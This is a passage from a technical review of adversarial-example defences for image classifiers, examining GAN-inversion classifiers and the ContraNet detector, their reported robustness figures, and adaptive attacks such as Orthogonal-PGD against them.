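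The system correctly labelled 97.5% of clean MNIST images and 84.5% of clean Fashion-MNIST images. Without the penalty on z, these figures fell to 86.7% and 82.1%. *Towards Vivid and Diverse Image Colorization with Generative Color Prior* (2021) reports that searching BigGAN, a conditional GAN for 1,000 ImageNet classes, also required a penalty. Without one, the search drifted to very large latent vectors and produced poor images.

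### Do the gradients help an attacker?

Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that their system doesn't obfuscate gradients, unlike Defense-GAN. Many inputs share the same closest generated image, so a small change to x often leaves Defense-GAN's reconstruction, and therefore the final classifier's output, almost unchanged. The inversion system compares each reconstruction with x itself. The paper gives the gradient of the distance as

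(G(z, c) − x) · (∂G/∂x − 1)

which is strictly the gradient of half the squared distance. Even if ∂G/∂x is zero or unusable, −(G(z, c) − x) remains, and the attacker can use it in the same way as the gradient of the ABS score.

This argument is sound, but it only rules out gradients that vanish inside the search. The random starting points can still lead to different reconstructions on different runs, which makes the gradient noisy. The attack also needs a lot of computation, because 40 attack steps with the real search would take 800,000 gradient steps per image. Even if the gradient of the distance is useful, the gradient of the attacker's objective may not be.

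### The attacks and their objective

The table shows the share of images that kept the correct label at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. In the transferred attacks, the attacker trained a substitute network on 160 images and on labels obtained by querying the system. The direct attacks used the inversion system's own gradients. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers.

| Attack | MNIST: inversion | MNIST: adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST: inversion | Fashion-MNIST: adversarial training |
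|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, transferred from substitute B | 96.1% | 96.5% | 77.6% | 73.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, transferred from substitute E | 95.6% | 96.7% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| Fast gradient sign, direct | 86.4% | 94.9% | 41.8% | 73.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, direct | 85.8% | 92.0% | 36.9% | 71.7% |

The direct attacks did more damage than the transferred ones, which suggests that the gradients were at least partly useful. However, the objective for the direct attacks was a poor choice. With S(i) as the negative of the lowest loss found for class i, y as the true label and C as the number of classes, the attacker maximised

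(1/C) · Σᵢ≠ᵧ max(0, 1 − S(y) + S(i))

If the true class leads every other class by more than 1, all the terms are zero and so is the gradient, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. In the four-pixel example, the clean image is 0.2 from the nearest A and 1.42 from the nearest B. Without the penalty on z, A leads by 1.22, so a gradient attack starting from the clean image would not change it. How often this happened in the experiments depends on the typical distances, but it could explain why projected gradient descent was barely stronger than a single step on MNIST. Attacking the difference between the true class and its closest rival would avoid this problem.

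The results for ABS are another reason to doubt the 85.8%. ABS uses a very similar score and labels clean digits more accurately, yet it kept only 8% accuracy at the same budget after Schott and colleagues combined all their attacks. Alirezaei and Tasdizen tested their inversion system against far fewer attacks. They also claim a large advantage over Defense-GAN, citing its 55% accuracy under BPDA, but that figure comes from a different attack with an L2 budget, and a later attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

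### What the construction guarantees

Alirezaei and Tasdizen call their method "robust by construction". They suspect that ordinary classifiers are fragile because they map many dimensions to few, which lets small changes to the input have large effects. A generator instead maps few dimensions to many, and it can produce only a limited set of images for each class. But the whole system still maps each image to one of ten labels, so it has boundaries between classes, and an attacker only needs to find a clean image near a boundary.

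The construction guarantees the same kind of bound as ABS. If we ignore the penalty on z, the label can't change until the perturbation reaches half the difference between the distances for the best and second-best classes. The construction doesn't ensure that this difference is large. Its size depends on which images the generator can produce for each class and on whether the search finds the closest one.

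### When the generator can draw the wrong images

The over-flexible B generator in the four-pixel example showed that a low-dimensional generator can reproduce an image of another class. Huh, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks*, found signs of the same problem in BigGAN. To edit photographs, they searched for latent vectors that reproduced 160 ImageNet pictures. With the best of 18 starting points, the L2 pixel error was 0.47 when the search began with the correct class and 0.51 when it began with a random one. The error on a learned metric rose more, from 0.33 to 0.40. These results suggest that pixel distance separates photographs by class only weakly, but they aren't a clean test of a fixed wrong label, because the search could also adjust the vector that encodes the class.

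The label had even less influence in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023). They used StyleGAN-XL, a conditional GAN that converts z and the label into intermediate vectors and then generates the image from them. Their search on CIFAR-10 changed the intermediate vectors directly, so the label only determined the starting point. The search usually ended at an image of the correct class, whatever class it had started from. This helped Thaker and colleagues, who wanted to recover the clean image and identify the type of attack. But it would defeat a reconstruction check, because the search could reproduce the input under almost any label.

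Searching for z with the label held fixed would prevent this, but Huh and colleagues note that real images are much harder to fit in a StyleGAN's original latent space. The intermediate space fits them easily because it has far more dimensions. The designer therefore has to choose between a search that reproduces clean images well and one that is constrained by the label.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen could have tested for overlap between the classes' generated images by adapting the pair search that Jalal and colleagues used. The adapted search would minimise ‖G(z, y) − G(z′, c)‖ over both latent vectors for two different classes y and c. Wherever it found a pair of nearly identical images, a tiny change could switch the label.

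The generator also cannot produce every image of a class. BigGAN usually puts objects in the centre, so it reproduces off-centre ones poorly. When Huh and colleagues let the search shift and resize the picture, the average pixel error fell from 0.48 to 0.38. *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019) found that a search could recover BigGAN's own images faithfully, but for real photographs it returned only images with related content. This suggests that much of the error came from the generator's limited range. In a generative classifier, a poor fit under the correct class reduces that class's lead over the others even before an attacker changes the image.

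### When the search misses the closest image

Suppose the generator for class A still produces images that are bright on the left, but brightness no longer rises steadily with z. It rises to 0.3 at z = 1, dips to 0.1 at z = 2 and then climbs to 1.2 at z = 4. For the clean image (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1), a gradient search that starts between 0 and 2 stops at z = 1, because any small step from there makes the fit worse. The search therefore finds a distance of 1.01 under A instead of 0.2. A is still a closer match than B, but the largest perturbation the system is guaranteed to withstand falls from 0.61 to 0.21.

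Restarts help if enough starting points lead to the best image. If half of them do, ten restarts will all miss it for about one image in a thousand, but if only 5% do, all ten will miss it 60% of the time. The clean accuracy of Alirezaei and Tasdizen's defence on MNIST rose with more restarts and more steps, so failing to find the best image probably caused some of its mistakes.

The problem is worse with BigGAN. Using the correct class and a standard gradient search, Huh and colleagues measured an average pixel error of 0.62 over the 18 starting points, compared with 0.47 for the best one. A bad start did more harm than beginning with a random class, which gave 0.51 at best. They got more consistent results by alternating gradient steps with a method that samples many latent vectors and shifts the sampling towards the best ones. This lowered the average error to 0.48 but needed many more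 evaluations of the generator. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) describes using an encoder to choose the starting point, which can save time but again gives the attacker an encoder to fool.

Thaker and colleagues proved that gradient descent can find the best latent vector at a steady rate if the gradient stays large in proportion to the remaining distance from that vector, so the search cannot get stuck on the way. This condition replaces the usual assumption that the generator's weights are nearly random. They checked it on small artificial generators and left open whether it holds for trained ones. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the image exactly, which should not be possible with a wrong label.

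When the search fails under a wrong label, the defence appears more robust than it is. An attacker may have moved x close to an image that the generator can produce for the wrong class, but if the search misses that image, the defence still picks the correct class and the attack counts as a failure. Athalye and colleagues saw a similar effect with Defense-GAN's imprecise search. The attacker may then succeed just by submitting the same image repeatedly, as with the deep Bayes classifier.

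## ContraNet: design and results against attackers unaware of it

Wang and colleagues' GAN search failed on CIFAR-10 because it copied even clean photographs poorly. ContraNet replaces the search with an encoder trained together with the generator to copy photographs. Yang and colleagues introduced ContraNet in 2021 as the second layer of MixDefense, whose first layer measured an image's noise to catch large perturbations. The 2022 version drops the noise test, keeps the learned metric and adds two tests.

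### The encoder and the generator

ContraNet's synthetic image is the reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), y). For 32 × 32 colour images, the encoder E has four convolutional layers and one linear layer, which reduce 3,072 colour values to a latent vector z of 80 numbers. The designers want z to carry low-level features such as colours and textures, and the label y to determine what the picture shows. As in a VAE, training penalises deviations of z from a standard normal distribution.

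As in other conditional models, the generator could still fail to use y if z contained the class information. Several other parts of the design make this less likely.

The first is conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer (the grid of values that one filter produces) to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. In ContraNet's generator, γ and β depend on the label:

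h′ = γ(y) · (h − μ)/σ + β(y)

Here h is a value in the channel, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and spread. For example, if a channel draws wheels, the generator can set that channel's γ close to zero when the label is "bird". Because the label adjusts channels throughout the generator, it can affect both coarse shapes and fine details. A label that entered only at the first layer might have little influence by the last.

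The generator also splits z into slices and sends them to its deeper layers, a technique borrowed from BigGAN. This makes copies of clean images more faithful but gives the encoder more ways to pass on details that the label should control.

The label is also an input to the GAN's discriminator, which learns a vector for each class. The discriminator's score for an image includes the inner product of the label's vector with the image's features. To score well, a synthetic image has to look real and match its label.

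### Matched and mismatched pairs

In the first phase of training, every image comes with its correct label. The encoder and generator minimise the sum of the penalty on z, the L2 distance between x and x′, a term for their structural similarity, and the GAN loss. A generator that copied everything from z and ignored the label could do well on all four terms, because a faithful copy of a truck also fits the label "truck".

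Yang and colleagues then add an auxiliary discriminator, which sees wrong labels too. It receives the difference between the input and the synthetic image, in two versions:

- matched: x − G(E(x), y), where y is the correct label
- mismatched: x − G(E(x), y′), where y′ is a wrong one.

Writing D for its score, it learns to minimise

max(0, 1 − D(matched)) + max(0, 1 + D(mismatched))

This loss is zero once matched differences score above 1 and mismatched ones below −1. The designers then freeze the auxiliary discriminator and add its loss to the generator's own. This trains the generator to lower the discriminator's loss rather than raise it, by making the generator's errors under wrong labels easy to tell from its errors under right ones.

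This could correct a fault like the over-flexible generator for class B in the four-pixel example. Given an A image and the label B, that generator reproduces the image almost exactly, so the difference is as small as it would be with a matching label, and the auxiliary discriminator can't tell the two cases apart. To reduce the loss, the generator has to stop drawing bright left-hand pixels under label B.

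This is the only step that trains the generator directly on wrong labels, so it is central to the check. Yet the paper presents it mainly as a way to make matched copies more faithful, and the instructions for the designers' code, cure-lab's *ContraNet*, mark it as optional. The paper doesn't compare detection rates with and without it. The evidence that the generator uses the label is a set of sample pictures in which the same traffic sign becomes a stop sign, a yield sign or a speed limit sign as the label changes. These pictures all start from clean images, so they don't show what happens when an attacker also manipulates z.

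### Three tests, any of which can reject

ContraNet applies three tests to the synthetic image and rejects the input if it fails any of them.

**The learned metric** uses two networks, one trained on real images and one on synthetic images, to extract features from x and x′. Training pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. A small three-layer network then takes both sets of features, 2,560 numbers in all, and classifies the pair as matching or not.

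**Structural similarity (SSIM)** is a fixed formula with nothing to train. For two patches a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, it is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ( (μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂) )

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical patches and falls below 0 when one patch is bright where the other is dark. In the four-pixel example, the clean image scores 0.98 against its reconstruction under A and −0.04 against its reconstruction under B. Dimming made the pixel differences small without changing which side was brighter, so the dimmed image that passed the squared-distance check as a B scores about −0.3, and SSIM would reject it.

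The third test is a discriminator that evaluates the synthetic image without access to the input. It relies on the generator producing unrealistic images when the latent vector and the label conflict. An attacker can't add noise to the synthetic image directly and can influence it only through the encoder and the label. If the generator could produce a convincing bird from a truck's latent vector, the other two tests would become easier, but this one would have no unrealistic features to detect.

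The published training formula for this discriminator also includes the image's true label, which the system can't know at test time. Yang and colleagues say the discriminator receives only the synthetic image, so the formula may contain an error.

Training takes place in five steps:

1. Train the encoder, generator and GAN discriminator on images with correct labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and generator, and train the auxiliary discriminator on matched and mismatched differences.
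3. Freeze the auxiliary discriminator, and train the encoder, generator and GAN discriminator further with its loss added.
4. Freeze the encoder and generator again, and train the third test's discriminator on synthetic images made under right and wrong labels.
5. Train the learned metric on pairs of real and synthetic images.

The finished system doesn't use the GAN discriminator or the auxiliary one.

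The false positives of the three tests add up. If each test independently rejected 5% of clean images, together they would reject 14%. To keep the total at 5%, Yang and colleagues set the SSIM threshold so loosely that it rejects almost no clean images.

### The cost to clean images

At a false-positive rate of 5%, accuracy on clean images fell from 95.50% to 92.02% on CIFAR-10, from 98.90% to 95.04% on GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes), and from 99.8% to 95.56% on MNIST. The second figure in each pair counts an image as correct if ContraNet accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one from the classifier.

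This definition makes it possible to estimate how many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes the check catches. The classifier mislabels 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images. If ContraNet rejects at most 5% of the images that the classifier gets right, the correctly labelled images it accepts make up at least 90.7% of all images. Rejected mistakes then account for at most 1.3 points of the 92.02%, so ContraNet catches at most 29% of the classifier's mistakes. If the 5% refers to all clean images, it catches at most 17%.

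A check on labels should work whatever made the label wrong, so this is a poor result. Ordinary mistakes probably involve unclear pictures or similar classes more often than attacks do, which would make them harder to catch. They may also explain why ContraNet's robust accuracy for PGD on CIFAR-10 (90.58%) is lower than its detection rate (92.6%). Robust accuracy also counts attacks that fail to fool the classifier, so it can't be lower than the detection rate on the same images. The detection rate probably leaves out images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack.

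ContraNet caught more of the mistakes of adversarially trained classifiers, which are less accurate on clean images. It raised one such classifier's accuracy, by the same measure, from 85.28% to 91.73%, so it must have caught at least 44% of that classifier's mistakes.

### Robust accuracy

In the main tests, the attacker doesn't know about ContraNet. All the attacks are untargeted, which makes the test harder in one respect, because the wrong label can be a class that resembles the right one. EAD is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the L1 norm of the change. The table gives robust accuracy over all attacked images, at false-positive rates of 5% and 3%.

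| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% | CIFAR-10, 3% | Traffic signs, 5% | Traffic signs, 3% | MNIST, 5% | MNIST, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.58% | 81.59% | 97.63% | 95.05% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.49% | 78.35% | 99.04% | 97.59% | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| EAD | 86.55% | 74.09% | 98.59% | 96.44% | 94.54% | 93.1% |

The first two attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The paper gives EAD an L1 budget of 8/255, which is probably a misprint, since it would allow a total change of only 0.03 across the image. In a longer version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also report PGD results for an L2 budget of 1. On CIFAR-10, these were 90.23% and 79.58%, almost the same as the earlier PGD results.

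ContraNet improves most on earlier label checks when the images are photographs. When attackers didn't know about the detector, the capsule networks' check missed most attacks on SVHN, while ContraNet stopped about nine in ten on CIFAR-10.

But that figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate. When the designers lowered the rate from 5% to 3%, the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled, from 9.4% to 18.4%. Many attacked photographs must therefore score only slightly worse than the worst-scoring clean ones. In the same tests, MagNet's robust accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell only from 82.82% to 81.29%, which put it ahead of ContraNet at the lower rate. The paper's claim that ContraNet leads all the other detectors by a large margin on CIFAR-10 holds at 5% but not at 3%.

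The 100% for PGD on MNIST is weak evidence for ContraNet, because most of the attacks seem to have failed to fool the classifier. Yang and colleagues also tested Feature Squeezing, which compares the classifier's outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it. It detected only 14.8% of PGD attacks on MNIST but had a robust accuracy of 96.7%. If the detection rate counts only attacks that fooled the classifier, then only about 4% of attacks did so, and an undefended classifier would have scored about 96%. This estimate fits Schott and colleagues' finding that an ordinary MNIST network keeps half its accuracy at an L-infinity size of 0.08, well above 8/255. It doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' statement that every attack could fool the unprotected classifier more than 98% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST is a better test, because nearly all of its attempts fooled the classifier.

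Yang and colleagues also added ContraNet to four adversarially trained classifiers and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that adjusts its own settings. The attacks again targeted only the classifiers, not ContraNet. Robust accuracy rose by 16 to 28 points, for example from 57.14% to 84.96%.

The designers looked at some of the Carlini-Wagner images that ContraNet had wrongly accepted and judged that many had come to resemble the class the classifier named. A change of at most 8/255 per pixel is hard to see, so some of the originals may have already looked ambiguous. The paper shows only a few examples and reports no ratings by other people.

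### Which test does the work

To see what each test contributes, Yang and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets of up to 0.5:

- The learned metric detected over 90% of attacks by itself at budgets from 0.03 to 0.07. Its detection rate dropped sharply above 0.1, where the images looked unlike anything in its training data.
- The third test's discriminator helped most at budgets from 0.1 to 0.2.
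- SSIM was useful only for very large changes, and only when the designers allowed more false positives. After they raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 8%, it detected 40% of attacks at a budget of 0.2 and 80% at 0.5.

For perturbations of 8/255, or about 0.03, ContraNet therefore relies almost entirely on the learned metric to detect PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. The other two tests add little against small perturbations, although Yang and colleagues expect the discriminator to matter more against attackers who know the defence.

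ContraNet's designers added PGD examples to the metric's training data to make it more robust, which affects how to interpret the claim that ContraNet makes no assumptions about the type of attack. Two of the four attacks in the main tests were PGD and a close relative, the basic iterative method. ContraNet did best on those two on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies of 90.58% and 91.45%. It reached 89.49% under Carlini-Wagner and 86.55% under EAD, so what it learned carries over to attacks of a different kind. But the paper doesn't report a version trained without PGD examples, so it doesn't show how much of the detection comes from comparing the pictures and how much from recognising traces of an attack.

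The 2021 version had a purer design in this respect. In MixDefense, Yang and colleagues trained the metric only on clean images and their reconstructions, using the loss

max( d(M(x), M(x⁺)) − d(M(x), M(x⁻)) + m, 0 )

where M extracts the features, x⁺ is the reconstruction under the correct label, x⁻ is the one under a wrong label, and m is a margin. The metric learned that the first should be closer to x than the second, and never saw an attacked image.

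### Larger images and similar classes

To test ContraNet on larger photographs, Yang and colleagues built a ten-class dataset from ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, with 4,800 training images and 200 test images per class. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99% to 95%. Robust accuracy was 93.85% under PGD and 95.8% under both Carlini-Wagner and EAD, all higher than on CIFAR-10.

However, each of the ten classes combines several ImageNet classes with similar meanings, which removes the cases that the designers name as a limitation. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and the generator's pictures of two of them may be almost the same. If they are, and an attacker changes the label from one breed to the other, the synthetic image will still match the input.

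Yang and colleagues argue that confusing similar classes is usually not a security problem, because mistaking one dog breed for another does little harm and any class that needs protection should be easy to recognise, like a stop sign. That is reasonable for dogs, but similar-looking classes can have very different consequences. Two speed-limit signs may differ by a single digit. In medical diagnosis, which the paper gives as one of its motivations, a small area of a scan may decide the label. The traffic-sign results are encouraging, but they are averaged over all signs, so they don't show how often the check misses a change from one speed limit to another.

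Yang and colleagues also tried shrinking large images for ContraNet while the classifier worked at full size. They used a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and trained the learned metric further to protect a classifier with 224 × 224 inputs. Robust accuracy was between 85.4% and 86.3%, and about 93% for traffic signs. An attacker might exploit the resizing, since certain changes to a large image turn it into a different picture when it is shrunk. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraNet can't detect such an attack on the classifier's own input, because the label matches the shrunken picture, and they recommend a separate defence for the resizing step.

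### What the check costs to run

ContraNet needs no search, but it still takes far more computation to run than the classifier it protects. Computation is measured here in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations.

| Component | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Generator | 9.42 | 3.83 |
| Learned metric | 5.82 | 0.18 |
| Discriminator | 2.41 | 0.62 |
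| Sum | 18.64 | 4.65 |
| DenseNet169, the CIFAR-10 classifier | 12.49 | 0.27 |

The check takes about 17 times as much computation as the classifier, mostly for the generator. The paper lists ContraNet's total as 10.35 million parameters, but the components add up to 18.64 million. The 2021 version had 10.35 million, so the listed total is probably left over from that version.

Yang and colleagues consider ContraNet's extra computation acceptable because the largest adversarially trained classifier in their comparison takes 38.78 GFLOPs, to which ContraNet would add only 12%. But the computation rises steeply with image size unless the images are shrunk first. They report that a 32 × 32 image takes 4.25% of the computation of a 256 × 256 image, which implies about 109 GFLOPs for the larger image.

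### What a rejection means when attacks are rare

The robust accuracy figures apply only to attacked images, but most systems receive far more clean images than attacked ones. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, t the share of attacks the check catches and f the false-positive rate. The share of rejected inputs that really are attacks is

pt / ( pt + (1 − p)f )

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and take ContraNet's figures for PGD on CIFAR-10:

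| | At 5% false positives | At 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 100 | 92.6 | 83.55 |
| Clean images rejected, out of 99,900 | 4,995 | 2,997 |
| Total rejections | about 5,090 | about 3,080 |
| Share of rejections that are attacks | 1.8% | 2.7% |

At the 5% setting, about 93 of some 5,090 rejections are attacks, so a person reviewing the rejections would look at about 55 images for every attack they found. Some of the other rejections are useful because the classifier mislabelled those images without an attack. But the clean-accuracy figures imply that ContraNet rejects at least 3.48% of all CIFAR-10 images even though the classifier labelled them correctly, which is about 3,480 of the 99,900 clean images.

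*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that detection research commonly uses a false-positive rate of around 5% but that practical systems may need a lower one, and it uses 0.1%. At that rate there would be only about 100 false alarms, and if ContraNet still caught 93 attacks, nearly half of all rejections would be attacks. It is unlikely to catch that many, since its detection rate already falls by nine points when the false-positive rate is lowered from 5% to 3%. Yang and colleagues give no detection rate for false-positive rates below 3%.

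## ContraNet against attackers who know it

None of the attackers in those tests knew about ContraNet. Its designers' 2021 paper, MixDefense, argued that an attacker who knew about it would have no usable gradient, and included a small case study. Their 2022 paper reported full adaptive attacks, the best of which got past the system on about 62% of images.

### The missing gradient

Yang and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could run an end-to-end gradient attack on the combined system, because ContraNet receives only a label from the classifier. The classifier produces this label by picking the class with the highest score. A tiny change to the image nearly always leaves the label unchanged, so the label has no useful derivative.

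The attacker doesn't need this derivative, because they already know which label they want. If the attack succeeds, the classifier will output the target class t and the generator will receive t. The attacker can therefore give t to the generator from the start:

1. Compute the classifier's loss for the target class, ℓ(x, t), as in any targeted attack.
2. Generate the synthetic image G(E(x), t). Here t is a constant, and E and G are ordinary neural networks, so the result is differentiable in x.
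3. Measure how strongly ContraNet's tests object to this pair of images, written D(x, G(E(x), t)).
4. Change x slightly to reduce ℓ(x, t) + λ · D(x, G(E(x), t)), where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Keep x within the budget and repeat.

In the early steps the classifier still outputs the original label, so the real system would generate a different picture from the attacker's. This doesn't hurt the attack, because the two pictures are the same once the classifier outputs t. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can repeat the procedure for each one, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 42 on the traffic signs.

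In the four-pixel example, if the encoder sets z to the mean of the right-hand pixels, the strict generator for class B gives a squared distance of x₁² + x₂² + (x₃ − x₄)²/2. At the clean image (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1), the gradient of this distance is (1.8, 2.2, 0, 0), and computing it doesn't require the classifier. The attacker should therefore dim the two left-hand pixels, which is the same attack that needed the smallest change to the image earlier.

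Yang and colleagues also argued that generative models resist attacks better than classifiers do. They cited Kos and colleagues, whose paper mainly demonstrates successful attacks on generative models.

### The traffic-sign case study

The case study in MixDefense used the gradient that the argument had ruled out. Yang and colleagues started with photographs of stop signs and fixed a wrong label, such as a speed limit of 30 or 120 km/h. They then used the fast gradient sign method, with L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, to change each photograph so that the synthetic image would resemble it as closely as possible. At every budget, the synthetic images they published still followed the wrong label, and a person could see that the images didn't match the stop sign.

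This test is weak because the fast gradient sign method takes a single step, while the attacks that broke earlier defences took hundreds. The paper also shows only pictures and doesn't report how many altered signs ContraNet rejected. An attacker has to satisfy the learned metric, but that metric is a neural network and might rate two pictures as similar when a person would call them different.

The second experiment let the attacker bypass the encoder and change the latent vector z directly. Yang and colleagues fixed the label at 30 km/h and again used the fast gradient sign method, with changes to z of 0.05 to 0.3. The generator still produced 30 km/h signs. They called this the strongest possible adaptive attack on ContraNet because it put no restrictions on z.

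This is partly right, since fooling the encoder can't achieve more than the best z would. A thorough search over z would show whether the generator can draw a stop sign under the wrong label, but the experiment takes only one step and limits it to 0.3 in each coordinate. Training pushes each coordinate of z towards a spread of 1. If z has 80 coordinates, as in the 2022 version, two typical latent vectors are about 12.6 apart, while the largest step in the experiment has a length of 2.7.

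Even a perfect search over z would leave out two of the attacker's options. The attacker can also alter the photograph so that the generator can match it more easily, or make the metric that compares the two images give a wrong result. In the 2022 tests, the metric was the best target.

### Combined losses

For the 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues gave the attacker every network in the finished system. They withheld only the two discriminators used in training. All these tests were on CIFAR-10. The attacks minimised the classifier's loss plus λ times a loss for ContraNet, which combined some or all of four terms:

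- the learned metric's cross-entropy, which is low when the metric considers the two images a match
- max(0, 1 − Dis), where Dis is the score that the third test's discriminator gives the synthetic image
- a structural similarity (SSIM) term
- the L2 distance between the input and the synthetic image.

The first attacks on ContraNet used targeted projected gradient descent for 200 steps, with λ = 1 and L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. Other runs used 400 steps. In the paper's curves, attacking the metric alone did the most damage at budgets below 0.1. Above 0.1, it helped to attack the discriminator too, and at the largest budgets the most effective attacks also included SSIM. This matches the results for attacks unaware of the detector, where each of ContraNet's tests was useful over a different range of budgets.

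The curve for attacks on the metric alone flattens at budgets above 0.1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the other two tests, which begin to reject the images. But an attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget, so any image that passes at 0.07 is also allowed at 0.4. A large budget also lets the attacker move a photograph a long way towards a real picture of the target class. A curve that levels off well above zero therefore reflects the limits of the attack more than the strength of the defence. Keeping λ at 1 may also have weakened the attack, because the best balance between two losses depends on their scales.

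The adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack used 1,000 iterations and nine steps of binary search. The designers tried six versions of the objective, and robust accuracy hardly varied:

| Terms added to the Carlini-Wagner objective | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Metric | 56.30% |
| Discriminator | 56.37% |
| Metric and discriminator | 56.25% |
| Metric, discriminator and SSIM | 56.09% |
| All four | 55.28% |
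| All four, multiplied by λ | 56.37% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the attack's bias toward small changes makes the metric the only test that matters. That would explain why adding other terms to the metric's loss made no difference, but not why attacking the discriminator alone worked as well as attacking the metric.

The 55.28% is also implausibly high for an attack with no fixed limit on the perturbation. The way the attack chooses its final image may explain this. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. If the designers' version did the same, without also requiring ContraNet to accept the image, it would return images that only just fooled the classifier, whatever terms they added to the loss. The paper doesn't specify how the attack chose its final images or report the perturbation sizes, so the 55.28% can't be matched to a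 perturbation budget.

### Orthogonal-PGD

The most damaging attack came from Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They designed it for systems in which an image has to fool both a classifier and a detector. They criticised weighted sums like the one above because an attack that minimises one may keep lowering the detector's score long after the detector has accepted the image, while the classifier still outputs the right label. They call this perturbation waste. Tuning λ may not prevent it, because the best value can change during the attack.

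Orthogonal-PGD has two update rules. Under the selective rule, the attack takes a step to reduce the classifier's loss whenever the classifier doesn't output the target class, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the detector's score.

With the selective rule, each step may undo the one before it. The orthogonal rule chooses between the two gradients in the same way, but first removes the part of the chosen gradient that would affect the other aim. If a is the chosen gradient and b the other one, the attack follows

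a − ( (a · b) / ‖b‖² ) · b

This is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves the other loss almost unchanged. Suppose that the image has two pixels, that the classifier's gradient is (1, 0) and that the detector's is (−0.6, 0.8). A step that reduces the classifier's loss by 1 unit would raise the detector's by 0.6. The orthogonal rule follows (0.64, 0.48) instead, which reduces the classifier's loss by 0.64 and leaves the detector's where it was. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two gradients in the projection, at least in the usual notation, but the accompanying text describes the rule given here.)

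Bryniarski and colleagues used the attack on four published detectors, targeting a random wrong class each time. With a budget of about 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, it succeeded on every image against all four. In its designers' tests, one of the four, the Honeypot (or Trapdoor) defence, had limited attackers to a 2% success rate at a budget of 0.01. Orthogonal-PGD raised this to 100%. Neither rule was always better. Against the Dense Layer Analysis detector at 0.01, the selective rule succeeded on 83% of images and the orthogonal rule on 37%.

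Another of the four detectors counts differences between neighbouring pixels, and counting isn't differentiable. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting with a differentiable approximation and attacked the approximation. The same approach might work on MixDefense's noise test, which Yang and colleagues considered safe from gradient attacks because it isn't trainable.

### The results on ContraNet

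Yang and colleagues ran Orthogonal-PGD on ContraNet for 1,000 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for the orthogonal rule, and the selective rule's results were within half a percentage point. "FP" is the false-positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues included 50% as an extreme that would be unacceptable in any real system.

| Classifier and losses attacked | 0.01, 5% FP | 0.01, 50% FP | 8/255, 5% FP | 8/255, 50% FP |
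|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, all four terms | 85.4% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary classifier, metric only | 79.3% | 95.7% | 38.1% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, metric only | 93.7% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 94.7% |

ContraNet did much better than the four earlier detectors, which all had a robust accuracy of 0% at a perturbation bound of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. But at these settings, gradient attacks succeeded 61.9% of the time when the attacker knew about ContraNet, up from 9.4% when the attacker didn't.

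Robust accuracy against an attacker who will accept any wrong label is probably lower than 38.1%. If each attack aimed for a single class, as in Bryniarski and colleagues' own tests, an attacker could run it for all nine wrong classes and keep any image that passed. Robust accuracy would then be the share of images on which all nine attempts failed. The paper doesn't report this figure.

Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of the classifier and of ContraNet were almost at right angles, which explains why the two update rules gave such similar results. When gradients are at right angles, a small step that helps fool one model doesn't make the other harder to fool. The finding therefore doesn't support their claim that the angle helps make fooling both difficult. The difficult case is when the gradients point in opposite directions. The finding is also unsurprising, because two random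 directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are almost always close to perpendicular.

### Why attacking less did more damage

ContraNet's robust accuracy was 63.7% when the attack targeted all four terms, but 38.1% when it targeted the metric alone. In both cases, an attack succeeded only if the image passed the whole system. So for at least a quarter of the images, the fuller attack failed to find an adversarial example that existed within the budget.

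The extra loss terms could do little to help the attack at this budget. The finished system never tests the L2 distance between the two images, and SSIM and the discriminator added little against small perturbations in the detector-unaware tests. An attack that tries to improve all of these uses part of its budget on tests that the image would probably have passed anyway. This is also perturbation waste, but it occurs within the detector's loss. Orthogonal-PGD can't prevent it, because it separates the classifier from the detector but treats the detector as a single function.

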